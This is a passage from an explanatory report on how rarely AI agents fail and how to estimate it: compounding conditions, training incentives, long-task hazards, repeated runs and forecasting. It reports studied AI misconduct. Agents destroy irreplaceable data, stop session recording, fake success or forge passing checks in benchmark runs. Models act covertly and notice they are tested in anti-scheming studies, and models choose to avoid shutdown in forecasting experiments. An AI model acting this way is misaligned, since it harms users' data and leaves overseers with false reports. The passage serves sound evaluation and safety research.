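Now suppose the company simplifies its administration by giving every agent a credential that covers the backups. One of the five conditions is now always present, so the disaster needs only the other four. Its probability rises twentyfold, to 0.05^4, or about 6 in a million, with no change to the model. If all of the vendor's customers did the same, the expected number of disasters across its 52 million runs would rise from 16 a year to 325. Tests that the vendor completed before the change would not reveal this increase.

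The conditions may also have a common cause. Suppose 1% of jobs take place while the company is moving to a new database system, and each condition has a 50% chance of being present during the move. Each condition can still have an average frequency of 5% over all jobs. But all five coincide in about 3 jobs in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.5^5), a thousand times as often as a developer would estimate by assuming they are independent and multiplying their average frequencies.

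In *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, John Wentworth argues that there are too many possible combinations of conditions to fix problems one at a time. He imagines a self-driving car with 100 subsystems, any six of which can interact in a new way, and counts 100^6, or a trillion, places where a problem could occur. That figure counts each group of six many times, in different orders. There are about 1.2 billion distinct groups, which is still far too many to fix one by one.

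The table applies the same idea to 100 conditions, each present in 5% of runs.

| Conditions needed together | Possible groups | How often a given group occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,950 | 1 run in 400 |
| 3 | 161,700 | 1 run in 8,000 |
| 4 | 3.9 million | 1 run in 160,000 |
| 5 | 75 million | 1 run in 3.2 million |
| 6 | 1.2 billion | 1 run in 64 million |

Each group of five conditions is very rare, but there are so many groups that more than half of all runs contain at least one. Most groups are harmless. If one in a million is dangerous, there are about 75 dangerous groups, and about one run in 42,500 contains one of them. A developer who investigates every disaster and corrects how the agent handles the group that caused it reduces the risk by little more than 1% each time.

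One reader of Wentworth's essay objected that failures aren't likely just because many are possible. The reader said that real self-driving cars fail for simpler reasons, such as software mistaking a woman holding a bicycle for a woman riding one. Wentworth replied that engineers who still have problems like that haven't started working on the long tail.

The best evidence that testing can reach most faults comes from conventional software. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) examined fault reports for medical devices, a web browser, a web server and a NASA database. Depending on the system, one or two factors were enough to trigger between 70% and 97% of the faults, and no fault needed more than six.

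If this holds for agents, testing is much more promising than Wentworth suggests. A given pair of conditions occurs together 2.5 times on average in 1,000 runs. A tester who can set the conditions at will needs only ten well-chosen runs to try every pair among 100 conditions in all four combinations (both present, both absent, or either one present alone).

Testing combinations of a few factors will probably work less well for agents, though. Kuhn and his colleagues could only study faults that somebody had found, and a fault that needs six rare factors may go unnoticed for years. A tester could also list the settings of the software they studied, but nobody has a complete list of the conditions an agent can meet, which include the wording of a colleague's message and a misleading comment in an old file. An agent can also act differently when it meets the same conditions again. If a dangerous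 pair of conditions makes it fail in a tenth of runs, a tester needs 29 runs with that pair for a 95% chance of seeing the failure.

Wentworth and Kuhn may both be right, because an agent's mistake usually requires fewer conditions than the disaster. In the invoice example, a shared name and a faulty script are enough for the agent to delete the wrong records, and they coincide once in 400 runs. The other three conditions determine whether the loss becomes permanent. A test that counts only permanent losses detects a failure only when all five conditions occur together. Testers should therefore count the dangerous action as a failure even when a backup makes it harmless.

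Engineers of physical structures can also prepare for rare conditions by testing under more stress than normal use will bring. A bridge that carries twice its expected load will probably carry a normal one. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this reasoning fails for software, because failures come from non-obvious combinations of events rather than from too much of any one kind of stress. An agent that can handle a database ten times the usual size may still delete a small one because its name is misleading.

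### What training can learn from a rare event

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, software scores each attempt, and the training process makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. Papers call one such attempt an episode. If a disaster has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring in an episode, the chance that it occurs at all in 100,000 episodes is

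1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 9.5%.

So nine training runs out of ten end without an example of the disaster. When one does occur, a pass-or-fail score gives it the same zero as a harmless slip. If 2% of the episodes end in failure, the disaster is one of about 2,000 zeros. Training even rewards the behaviour if the automatic check misses the damage.

Training can also teach an agent to skip precautions. Suppose a successful run earns 1 point, and the developer deducts 0.001 points for the extra time the agent takes to check a database before changing it. If the check prevents a disaster that would forfeit the point in one run in a million, it saves an average of 0.000001 points per run. The deduction is a thousand times larger than that, so the agent scores higher by skipping the check. But if the disaster would lose the company $10 million, the check is worth $10 a run and might cost only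 a few cents.

A far larger penalty for disasters can fix the incentive only if a disaster happens during training. Even then, that single episode can outweigh all the others and make training unstable, which is one reason developers often cap or rescale rewards. A better approach is to penalise the skipped check itself, since that happens often enough for training to correct it.

### How one mistake leads to another

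Agents also learn by imitation, from records of people or other models doing a task well. These records rarely include serious mistakes, such as accidentally deleting half a database table, so they contain few examples of how to respond to one. An agent that makes an unusual mistake can end up in a situation its training never covered, where it is more likely to make another.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Suppose an agent has a chance ε of making a mistake at each step while it is in familiar situations, and the task has T steps. In the worst case it never recovers from its first mistake, and every later step goes wrong too. A mistake at the first step then ruins T steps, a mistake at the second ruins T − 1, and so on. The expected number of bad steps is at most

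ε × [T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = ε × T × (T + 1) / 2.

If an agent doesn't recover from its mistakes, the average number of bad steps in a task can grow roughly with the square of the task's length. With one mistake in 10,000 steps, a 100-step task has up to about 0.5 bad steps on average, and a 1,000-step task has up to about 50. If the agent recovered immediately from every mistake, the averages would be 0.01 and 0.1.

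A long-running agent can itself create rare combinations of conditions. The five conditions in the earlier calculation were facts about the company that were true before the agent started. During a long run, the agent's earlier actions add new conditions, such as a half-finished merge or a temporary table that it did not remove. A test made up of short tasks would include few such conditions.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) show in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the quadratic growth can be avoided. They study imitation with the logarithmic loss, the standard way to train language models to predict text. The number of examples needed for a given accuracy doesn't have to grow with the horizon at all, provided that the total reward for a run stays within a fixed range and the model can represent the expert's behaviour without too much complexity. Their experiments include text generation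 and standard control tasks, which gives some reason to think the result applies in practice.

That is reassuring about ordinary performance on long tasks, but less so about disasters, because of the condition on the range of rewards. When the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the guaranteed limit on the agent's average shortfall is proportional to that range. If the worst outcome costs $10 million instead of $100, the limit in dollars is 100,000 times higher, and the agent needs about 100,000 times as many examples to bring it back down. A loss cap would reduce the range directly.

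### Habits that cover unseen combinations

There is a good argument that this matters less than it seems. People don't need to experience every possible accident to avoid most of them. An engineer who always checks what a command will delete, and always confirms that a backup works, is protected against thousands of combinations she has never thought about. If an agent learned the same habit, it wouldn't need to see the five conditions together, because the records can be lost only through a deletion.

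A habit such as checking before deleting is also much easier to test than a disaster. Suppose an agent deletes something in one run in ten. A test of 30,000 runs would include about 3,000 deletions, and if the agent checked before every one, the rule of three would put its rate of skipped checks below 1 in 1,000. If skipped checks were unrelated to the dangerous conditions, and the check always worked, the chance of disaster would fall from 3 in 10 million to at most 3 in 10 billion. Developers could not run enough tests to confirm a rate that low by counting disasters.

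Both of those assumptions are doubtful. If the staging copy and the live database have the same name, an agent that checks the name will see what it expects and carry on, so the condition that makes the check necessary also makes it fail. An agent may also be more likely to skip the check late in a long run, or when a colleague's message calls the job urgent, and those may be the runs in which other things have already gone wrong. The risk depends on how often the agent checks under dangerous conditions, but a test of ordinary deletions mostly measures how often it checks under safe ones.

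Asking a model what it would do isn't enough either. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, criticise safety tests that describe a situation in a few lines and ask the model how it would act. One of their example questions states plainly that a new version will replace the model tomorrow and that the model could secretly copy itself. An agent at work would have to infer the same facts from an email about a product launch, surrounded by messages about lunch and a fire safety policy. A model might also say that it always checks for backups, yet fail to notice that a command calls for the check. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that current methods of training models to behave well share this weakness, though they describe their evidence as preliminary and the question as open.

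The reader of Wentworth's essay who expected good generalisation to cover rare cases also raised a counterargument, which Wentworth thought was roughly right. A system might become very good at getting things done in new situations without becoming equally good at working out what people want. An agent with write access might then find an ingenious way around a permission restriction that someone had set on purpose.

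Some experimental evidence suggests that general principles partly carry over to new situations. Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, trained OpenAI models to read and reason about a short set of rules against covert action, such as secretly breaking a restriction or lying about it. On 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. Such a large improvement from general rules makes it hard to maintain that every combination of conditions needs its own fix.

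Still, 0.4% is one run in 250, and because the tests were designed to provoke bad behaviour, it is weak evidence of the rate in normal use. The models also often reasoned that they were being tested. Schoen and colleagues found that this awareness made covert actions less common, so some of the improvement might disappear in real work. They studied deliberate concealment, and the same training might affect careless deletions differently.

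### Searching for failures on purpose

If a dangerous combination occurs in 3 runs in 10 million, a developer can wait for it or set it up deliberately. Adversarial training takes the second approach. People or other models search for inputs that make a model fail, the developer trains the model on those inputs, and the search repeats. A tester who sets up all five conditions from the invoice example can study them in every run and produce as many training examples as needed.

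Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, made an early attempt to reach very high reliability this way. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to reject story continuations in which somebody gets hurt. Contractors searched for injuries that the classifier missed, and the researchers added these to its training data. The average time contractors needed to find a new failure rose from 20 minutes to 44, or from 13 to 26 with a tool that suggested changes to the text.

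So the classifier became about twice as hard to fool, which is progress but still far from never failing. In a later assessment, *Takeaways from Our Robust Injury Classifier Project*, Redwood concluded that the project had fallen well short of its aim. The researchers still found failures by sampling at random, and adversarial training hadn't reduced the rate of these failures. This suggests that fixing the failures found by a deliberate search may not remove the ones that occur by accident.

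More recent defences have also proved weaker than they looked in their developers' own tests. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences for language models, some of which relied on training the model to resist attacks. For most of the defences, the developers had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

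These results are poor estimates of how often accidents happen, because an attacker keeps changing the input until the agent makes a mistake, and a company's database doesn't. An agent that a determined expert can fool nine times out of ten might go years without meeting such an input by chance. The results do show how little a developer can conclude from failing to find such inputs, since the same defences looked nearly perfect until somebody searched in a different way.

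The search for accidental failures is limited to the conditions testers think to try. Testers can add conditions from past incidents, as OpenAI did when it built new evaluations from failures in internal use, and statistical methods can estimate some rare probabilities with far fewer runs than the rule of three requires. But until someone at the holiday-flat company notices that the two databases share a name, a tester has no particular reason to include the shared name in the simulation.

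## Experiments on long tasks and repeated runs

Most benchmarks run each task once, so they can't show whether an agent that succeeded would succeed again. Researchers have recently repeated tasks, made them longer, and read finished runs step by step. These experiments are far too small to measure the rate of one-in-a-million disasters, but they show differences between agents that don't appear in the average success rate.

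### Two agents that succeed 90% of the time

Agents C and D both score 90% on a benchmark of ten tasks. C has a 90% chance of succeeding at each task. D always succeeds at nine of the tasks and always fails at the tenth. The measure that separates them is pass^k, the probability that k separate runs of the same task all succeed. If pᵢ is the chance of success at task i and there are T tasks,

pass^k = (p₁^k + p₂^k + … + p_T^k) / T.

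| Runs of each task (k) | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 81% | 90% |
| 8 | 43% | 90% |
| 30 | 4% | 90% |

An engineer could soon learn which job not to give D. With C, she would have to check every job every time, because she can infer very little from yesterday's success about whether C will succeed today. Retrying helps with C, provided that somebody notices the failure and it did no lasting damage.

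Real agents fall between the two. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites a result from τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service. OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single runs and passed eight runs in a row on 25% of tasks. If it had a 61% chance on every task, it would have passed eight in a row on only about 2% of them (0.61^8). So it must have solved some tasks almost every time and others rarely.

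Like the average error rate, pass^k counts a misspelt variable and a deleted database as one failure each. Rare disasters also barely change it. A 1-in-100,000 chance of disaster in each run lowers pass^8 by less than 0.01 percentage points.

### Reliability against accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues use a related consistency score, which averages (2p − 1)² over all the tasks, where p is the agent's probability of success on a task. C would score 0.64 and D would score 1. An agent that failed every time would also score 1, because the score depends only on whether repeated runs agree.

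Rabanser and colleagues group their twelve measures into four dimensions: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Robustness is how well the agent copes with reworded instructions, failing tools and changed data formats. Predictability is how well its stated confidence matches its results. The overall reliability score excludes safety.

They ran every task five times and turned off random sampling for models that support this, so most of the remaining variation came from sources such as server load and rounding. The tasks were 165 questions from GAIA, which require browsing the web and working with files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The original airline set had 50 tasks, but other researchers had found wrong answers or ambiguous instructions in 24 of them.

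Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Consistency remained low for all models. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models can solve a task in more ways and don't always use the same one.

The models also tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. The order could matter a great deal for an agent with write access. If it deletes a table before making a backup, the backup won't contain that table.

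To test robustness, Rabanser and colleagues injected faults into tool calls at a rate of 20% and had GPT-4o reword the instructions. Most models did about as well with the faults as without them. Rewording reduced accuracy more, and the loss was much larger for some models than for others. A developer who has tested an instruction such as "do not touch the live database" in one wording should therefore be cautious about assuming that it works in another.

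Rabanser and colleagues asked the models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 after each task. In recent models, the ratings match the overall success rate better. On GAIA, though, the models have not become noticeably better at rating their failures lower than their successes, and some of the newest have become worse. Unless failures get lower ratings, an operator can't use the ratings to choose which runs to check.

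The safety results were more encouraging. The newest models violated fewer constraints on τ-bench, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. The most common was charging or refunding the wrong amount. But GPT-4o, by now an old model, judged the violations, and each model had only 130 runs, five for each of 26 tasks. Even if none of those runs contained a severe violation, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 2.3% on the rate. The real upper bound is higher because repeated runs of the same task are less informative than runs of different tasks.

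### What happens as tasks get longer

Khanal and colleagues tested whether reliability declines as tasks get longer. They wrote 396 tasks, divided equally among software engineering, web research and document processing, and among four bands of length. Tasks in the shortest band would take a person up to five minutes, and those in the longest at least two hours. Ten open-source models attempted each task three times with each of two sets of surrounding software, which produced 23,392 completed runs.

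Each task had several weighted parts, so an agent could earn partial credit. In software engineering, the average credit fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest. In document processing, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Khanal and colleagues point out that the time a person needs can be far out of proportion to the number of actions an agent needs. An agent might take one action to read a document that takes a person an hour. Human hours therefore don't reliably predict how much riskier a longer job will be, at least across different kinds of work.

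The ranking of the models also changed with task length, and some models moved several places between medium and very long tasks. An operator who chose a model based on half-hour tasks might not have the best one for a task that takes all afternoon.

The strongest models' success rates varied at least 2.37 times as much across long tasks as across short ones. For mid-tier models, the ratio was at most 1.26. Khanal and colleagues interpret the higher ratio as a sign of ability rather than a defect, because the success rates of a model that fails nearly every long task vary very little across those tasks.

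They also looked for what they call meltdowns, in which an agent stops making coherent progress and begins to loop, contradict itself or invent the output of its tools. Their detector looks at which tools the agent used in its last five calls and calculates the entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of those calls that went to tool i. Five calls to the same tool give an entropy of 0, and calls to five different tools give the maximum, about 1.6. A meltdown begins when the entropy passes a threshold and has also risen sharply. By this definition, the strongest models had the most meltdowns, in up to 19% of runs. Khanal and colleagues attribute this to the more ambitious strategies that these models attempt.

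That figure is hard to interpret. An agent that keeps repeating the same call has an entropy of 0, so the detector would miss one of the behaviours it was built to find. It might also flag an agent that finishes reading and starts to search, edit and test in quick succession, as a capable agent should. Khanal and colleagues set the thresholds using hand-labelled runs, which gives some protection against this. Still, 19% is a rate of disorganised tool use, and the rate of destructive actions could be much lower.

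Adding a memory of earlier steps didn't improve long-task results for any of the ten models, and it made them worse for some. Three runs of each task give little evidence about high reliability on any particular task. An agent with a 90% chance of success would pass all three runs 73% of the time.

### Does the risk rise or fall during a run?

Longer tasks fail more often, but that leaves open when in a run the failures happen. The hazard rate is the chance that an agent fails at the next moment of a run, given that it hasn't failed so far. If the hazard rate has a constant value λ, the chance of completing a task of length t is

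S(t) = e^(−λt).

Such an agent has a half-life, like a radioactive atom. If it succeeds at half of all one-hour tasks, it succeeds at a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord observed in 2025 that this simple model fitted METR's data well, with t measured in human working time.

Other researchers then tried a more flexible formula, the Weibull curve:

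S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ).

Here s sets the time scale and κ sets the shape. The hazard rate is constant if κ is 1, falls during the task if κ is below 1 and rises if κ is above 1. In January 2026, Fergus Hamilton reported a κ of about 0.37 for humans and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models. In February, Ord gave up his earlier hypothesis and concluded that the hazard rate declines during a task. If he is right, an agent that has worked for three hours without a failure has become safer, and an operator could reasonably watch it less closely.

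Zhao shows that this conclusion doesn't follow, because METR's curve combines many different tasks. For example, if half of an agent's tasks are hard, with a constant hazard of 1 failure per hour, and the other half are easy, with a constant hazard of 0.1, the average hazard starts at 0.55. After three hours, about 95% of the runs on hard tasks have failed, so nearly all the surviving runs are on easy tasks. The average hazard has fallen to about 0.16, although no individual run has become safer. Ord had mentioned this possibility himself in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

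Zhao's proof goes further, because it shows that the same curve could also come from tasks whose hazard rises. He supposes that the chance of success on a task of length t is

p = exp(−Z × (t/s)^k),

where Z is the difficulty of the particular task and k determines whether the hazard within a task falls (k below 1), stays constant (k = 1) or rises (k above 1). METR fits its data with a curve of the form

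S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the 50% time horizon and β is the steepness. Zhao proves that any k of at least β can produce exactly this curve, given a suitable spread of difficulty among the tasks. If β is 0.8, then a falling hazard with k = 0.8, a constant hazard and a steeply rising hazard with k = 2 all fit perfectly, and more data of the same kind would never separate them. The curve can rule out falling and constant hazards, but only if β is above 1. It can never rule out a rising one.

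### What repeated runs add

Repeating the tasks can separate the three cases. If an agent runs the same task twice, and the runs are independent, the chance that both succeed is

p² = exp(−2Z × (t/s)^k).

The chance of succeeding twice in a row at a task equals the chance of succeeding once at an equally difficult task that is 2^(1/k) times as long. With a constant hazard, passing a task twice is as hard as passing a task of twice the length once. Passing twice is easier than passing the longer task if the hazard rises over time, and harder if it falls. The distance between the curve for one success and the curve for two successes in a row therefore gives k.

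The differences are large enough to measure. If β is 0.8, the chance of two successes in a row at the 50% horizon is 33% when k is 0.8, 36% when k is 1 and 43% when k is 2.

METR's repeated runs of the same task agree with each other more often than independent runs would. Zhao cites Fithian's re-analysis, in which all of a model's runs of a task ended the same way in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Zhao also cites a calculation that the horizon for passing four runs in a row is about 2.3 times shorter than the horizon for passing one, whereas under a constant hazard it would be four times shorter.

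Zhao then estimates k from two public releases of METR's data, with 170 and 228 tasks. No model showed statistically clear evidence of a falling hazard. In the older release, the estimates for the five strongest models all pointed to a rising hazard, even when he compared only runs that METR had launched at different times. The estimate of k for GPT-5, for example, was roughly 3 to 4. In the newer release, nine of the ten strongest models showed a rising hazard when he used all the tasks, but none did when he used only tasks that METR had timed people doing.

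These estimates depend on several assumptions that METR's data can't confirm:

- Runs of the same task are independent. If runs launched together share a faulty server, they succeed or fail together, and the hazard appears to rise more than it does.
- Long tasks have the same spread of difficulty as short ones, once the formula has accounted for their length.
- METR's curve has the right shape, and METR's choice of which tasks to repeat didn't distort the sample.
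- A two-hour task is like the first two hours of a four-hour task.

The last assumption is the most doubtful. METR never measured one task at several lengths, so a k above 1 could mean that tasks that take people longer are disproportionately harder for agents. In that case the estimate would not describe what happens during a run. An experiment could settle this by running agents many times on the first quarter, the first half and the whole of the same job.

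The paper is a preprint by a single author, who writes that AI assistants did much of the derivation and that he checked the proofs himself. The central step, the calculation with p², is short enough for a reader to verify, so the negative result seems solid. Nobody has yet shown whether agents become safer or more dangerous as a run goes on.

### Why forecasts at 99.9% depend on the answer

The dispute makes little difference to an agent's 50% horizon, which METR measures fairly directly. It makes an enormous difference at the success rates an operator would want before granting write access. Take a job that a person needs 12 hours to do, and at which an agent succeeds half the time. The table shows how short the agent's part of the job would have to be to reach higher success rates, using

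t = 12 hours × (ln(1/q) / ln 2)^(1/k),

where q is the desired success rate.

| Hazard during the job | 80% success | 99% success | 99.9% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling (k = 0.8) | 2.9 hours | 4 minutes | 12 seconds |
| Constant (k = 1) | 3.9 hours | 10 minutes | 1 minute |
| Rising (k = 2) | 6.8 hours | 87 minutes | 27 minutes |

All three agents could have the same horizon curve. At 80% success, the longest time in the table is a little over twice the shortest, but at 99.9% it is about 135 times the shortest.

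Whether the hazard rises or falls during a run also affects how an operator should organise the work. Suppose an agent fails at a job 10% of the time, and the operator splits the job into ten equal pieces, each starting afresh from a checked result. If the hazard rises with k = 2, the chance of any failure drops to about 1%. If the hazard is constant, the chance stays at 10%. If the hazard falls with k = 0.8, the chance rises to about 15%, because the agent goes through the dangerous early stage ten times.

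All of these calculations count failures equally, regardless of severity. The hazard of a disaster could rise during a run even if the hazard of ordinary failures fell. In the invoice job, the agent is most likely to hit a missing file or a misspelt variable near the start, but it can't damage the live database until the final command.

### Errors that lead to more errors

One reason to expect a rising hazard is that a mistake can cause further mistakes, as in Ross and Bagnell's worst case for imitation. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) tested this with a very simple task in which models kept a running total over many turns. When the researchers planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes in later ones. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before answering did not. Because the researchers controlled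 which errors appeared in the record, they could be fairly sure that those errors caused the later mistakes, though keeping a running total is very different from real work.

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a larger study of more realistic work, *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. They examined 2,518 runs on three benchmarks: 1,851 of command-line tasks, 565 of software repairs and 102 of biological data analysis. The command-line and software runs came from five models released in 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Two people independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled their disagreements.

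In software repair, steps were wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. For command-line tasks, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Rahman and colleagues combine all the models in these figures, so it isn't clear whether models that reason first were again an exception.

Part of this difference would appear even if one mistake never caused another, because an agent that has just made a mistake is more likely to be working on a task that is too hard for it. Zhao identified the same problem in the horizon curves. Rahman and colleagues asked a language model to separate new mistakes from the consequences of earlier ones. The share of mistakes that were new fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third, which suggests that earlier mistakes do cause later ones.

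After making a first mistake, agents completed the task in only 30.5% of runs. The rate was 72% in software repair and 19% in command-line tasks, even though agents on command-line tasks were more likely to notice that something had gone wrong. Within each kind of task, noticing the mistake made almost no difference to whether the agent recovered. Rahman and colleagues attribute the higher recovery rate in software repair to feedback from tests, which show the agent when a change is wrong and confirm when it has been corrected.

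That explanation is worrying for destructive mistakes, because deleting the only backup doesn't make a test fail or print an error message. An agent that has done it gets none of the feedback that helps agents recover from mistakes in software repair. An operator also can't rely on the end of the run to show that something went wrong, since the last step looked correct in about 84% of the failed software and command-line runs.

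### Harm in runs that passed

Rahman and colleagues found real benchmark runs like the earlier hypothetical one, in which a merging script scrambled couples' bookings and still passed its test. In one, an agent building a software project ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find. The directory held the only copy of an experiment with weeks of computation in it. The agent then finished building the project, and the benchmark recorded a success.

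In other runs, an agent deleted the software packages installed in its environment, and another stopped the process recording its session. Many of the unsafe actions came late in long runs, when the agent was low on resources and deleted files to keep going.

Rahman and colleagues report that between 3 and 14 of the runs that passed included an irreversible, destructive action. Their other figures imply about 1,147 passing runs, which puts the rate between 0.3% and 1.2%. The agents were working in test environments, and the rate in real work could be higher or lower. At the same rate, a company with a thousand successful jobs a week would have between 3 and 12 such runs each week.

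The range is wide because the two language models that judged the actions disagreed. Rahman and colleagues first used a keyword search to pick out suspicious actions. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash then each read the whole run and decided whether each action was necessary, whether it was reversible and whether the agent had acknowledged the risk. Both models come from Google, so they may make some of the same mistakes, and the true number could lie outside the range.

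The main judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 65 unsafe actions across all passing and failing runs. The most common were overwriting files (19), deleting data (17) and destroying databases (13). By its assessment, none was necessary for the task, 75% were irreversible, and the agent acknowledged a risk in only 3%. At most 14 passing runs included an irreversible action, so most of the damage probably happened in failed runs. This gives some support to the view that agents that make fewer errors will also do less harm.

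A simple pattern search would have missed 77% of the unsafe actions. The paper doesn't explain how this fits with the keyword search that began the audit. The human annotators had marked 54% of the unsafe steps as correct, because they were looking for steps that led the task away from a solution, and an agent can delete somebody's files without doing that. Training an agent on those labels would reward some of the destructive actions.

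Some agents also faked success. They wrote placeholder code, simulated a finished run or forged a passing check, most often in open-ended scientific tasks that had no automatic test to catch this. Rahman and colleagues don't say how many runs this affected. They found the pattern while reading the only 48 mistakes, out of 6,967, that fitted none of their categories.

All these figures are best treated as provisional. The preprint still has placeholders for some results, and it gives the size of the collection as 2,620 runs in one place and 2,518 in others. Language models also did badly when Rahman and colleagues tested them against the human annotators. The best of six leading models, which included Gemini 3.1 Pro, found the exact first mistake in 27% of the failed software runs and 32% of the failed command-line runs. Judging an action that a search has already picked out is easier, but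 these results give little confidence in a count that relies on two such models.

Rahman and colleagues also trained a small model, Scout, to find mistakes. When an agent attempted each task several times and Scout chose which attempt to keep, the success rate on a set of command-line tasks rose from 81.8% to 90.2%. This works as long as the agent makes each attempt on a separate copy of the environment. On a live database, the agent would already have made any deletions in the attempts Scout rejected.

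## Forecasting and simulating rare failures before release

Developers have several ways to learn about failures too rare to turn up in an ordinary test. They can measure how close a model came to failing and extrapolate from the nearest misses. They can alter the model so that it fails often, count the failures and correct for the alteration. They can also have a new model redo work an older one did for real users. Researchers have had some success with each approach, but mostly on single answers, which are much easier to produce and check than an agent's runs.

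### Extrapolating from near misses

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same input can therefore lead to a harmless output in one run and a destructive one in the next. The elicitation probability of an input is the probability that an output sampled from the model in response to it shows a specified behaviour.

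If an agent completes 1,000 test jobs without deleting anything it shouldn't, one of those jobs may still have had an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 and another 1 in a billion. A pass-or-fail test records both as passes. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the difference between such inputs to forecast what will happen on far more inputs than anyone has tested. Their method has four steps:

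1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test input.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of inputs that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line to the ten points and extend it to shares too small to test, such as one input in 100,000.

The line has the form

ln(share of inputs that score above ψ) = aψ + b,

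where a and b come from the fit. The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, those values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, in which the plot becomes straight at the top end.

If the line is straight, −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of inputs grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest job in every 100 has an elicitation probability of 1 in a million, and the riskiest in every 1,000 has one of 1 in 10,000. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, and it should fall by a third of its current value with each further tenfold increase.

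| Number of jobs | Elicitation probability of the riskiest job | How the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

Running each of the 1,000 jobs once would almost certainly reveal no failures, but the forecast is that 100,000 jobs will include one that fails about once in 60 attempts.

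In February 2025, Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, two Anthropic models since replaced by newer ones, and on their base models. Another model wrote 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers measured elicitation probabilities on 100 to 1,000 requests and forecast the highest one among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast 90,000.

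The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of roughly 3,000 or more on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so the average absolute error was still less than two percentage points.

A simpler method, which fitted one bell-shaped curve to all the scores, underestimated the worst request 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the method that used only the ten highest scores. Here too, typical inputs did not predict the extreme ones well.

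An operator usually cares less about the riskiest job than about the chance that any job ends badly. For n jobs run once each, that chance is

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ),

which is the earlier formula for compounding risk with a separate probability for each job. Forecasts of this figure from 1,000 test requests were wrong by a factor of about 20 on average. Jones and colleagues also found that it can be high even when no single request has a high elicitation probability, because many small ones add up.

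In the experiment closest to agents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions under 100,000 sets of standing instructions, each giving it a different role and personality. One of the options was, for example, to avoid being shut down. Forecasts of the highest probability of choosing such an option were wrong by an average of 0.05. The average error was 0.14 in cases where no tested instructions had pushed that probability above one half, and these are the cases where a developer needs a forecast. The model only chose between two written options, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that it might behave differently in more open situations.

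Applying the method to real runs would take a lot of computation. In most of these experiments, Jones and colleagues chose one exact sentence that contained dangerous information and computed the probability that the model would write it, which takes a single calculation. But an agent can delete a database through thousands of command sequences, so a developer would have to estimate the probability by running the agent many times on every job. A hundred eight-hour runs on each of 1,000 jobs would add up to 91 years of running time, and 100 runs can't reliably distinguish an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000 from zero. The researchers did sample repeatedly in one smaller experiment, with at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 requests. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the worst request would work more than half the time.

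### When the real inputs differ from the test inputs

Jones and colleagues assume that the test inputs and the real ones come from the same source, and they didn't test what happens when the sources differ. In the earlier example of the wiped database, the live system and the staging copy shared a name in one real job in 10,000 but in none of the test jobs. A line fitted to the test jobs would forecast the results of 100,000 more jobs without a shared name, so it could be accurate about those jobs and still fail to predict the wiped database.

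Drawing the test jobs from real work would only partly help. A random sample of 1,000 real jobs has a 90% chance (0.9999^1000) of containing no shared name. The ten highest scores would then come from jobs that are risky for other reasons, and they would not reveal a separate group of much more dangerous jobs. Jones and colleagues note that a test set might be too small to capture how the extreme tail behaves.

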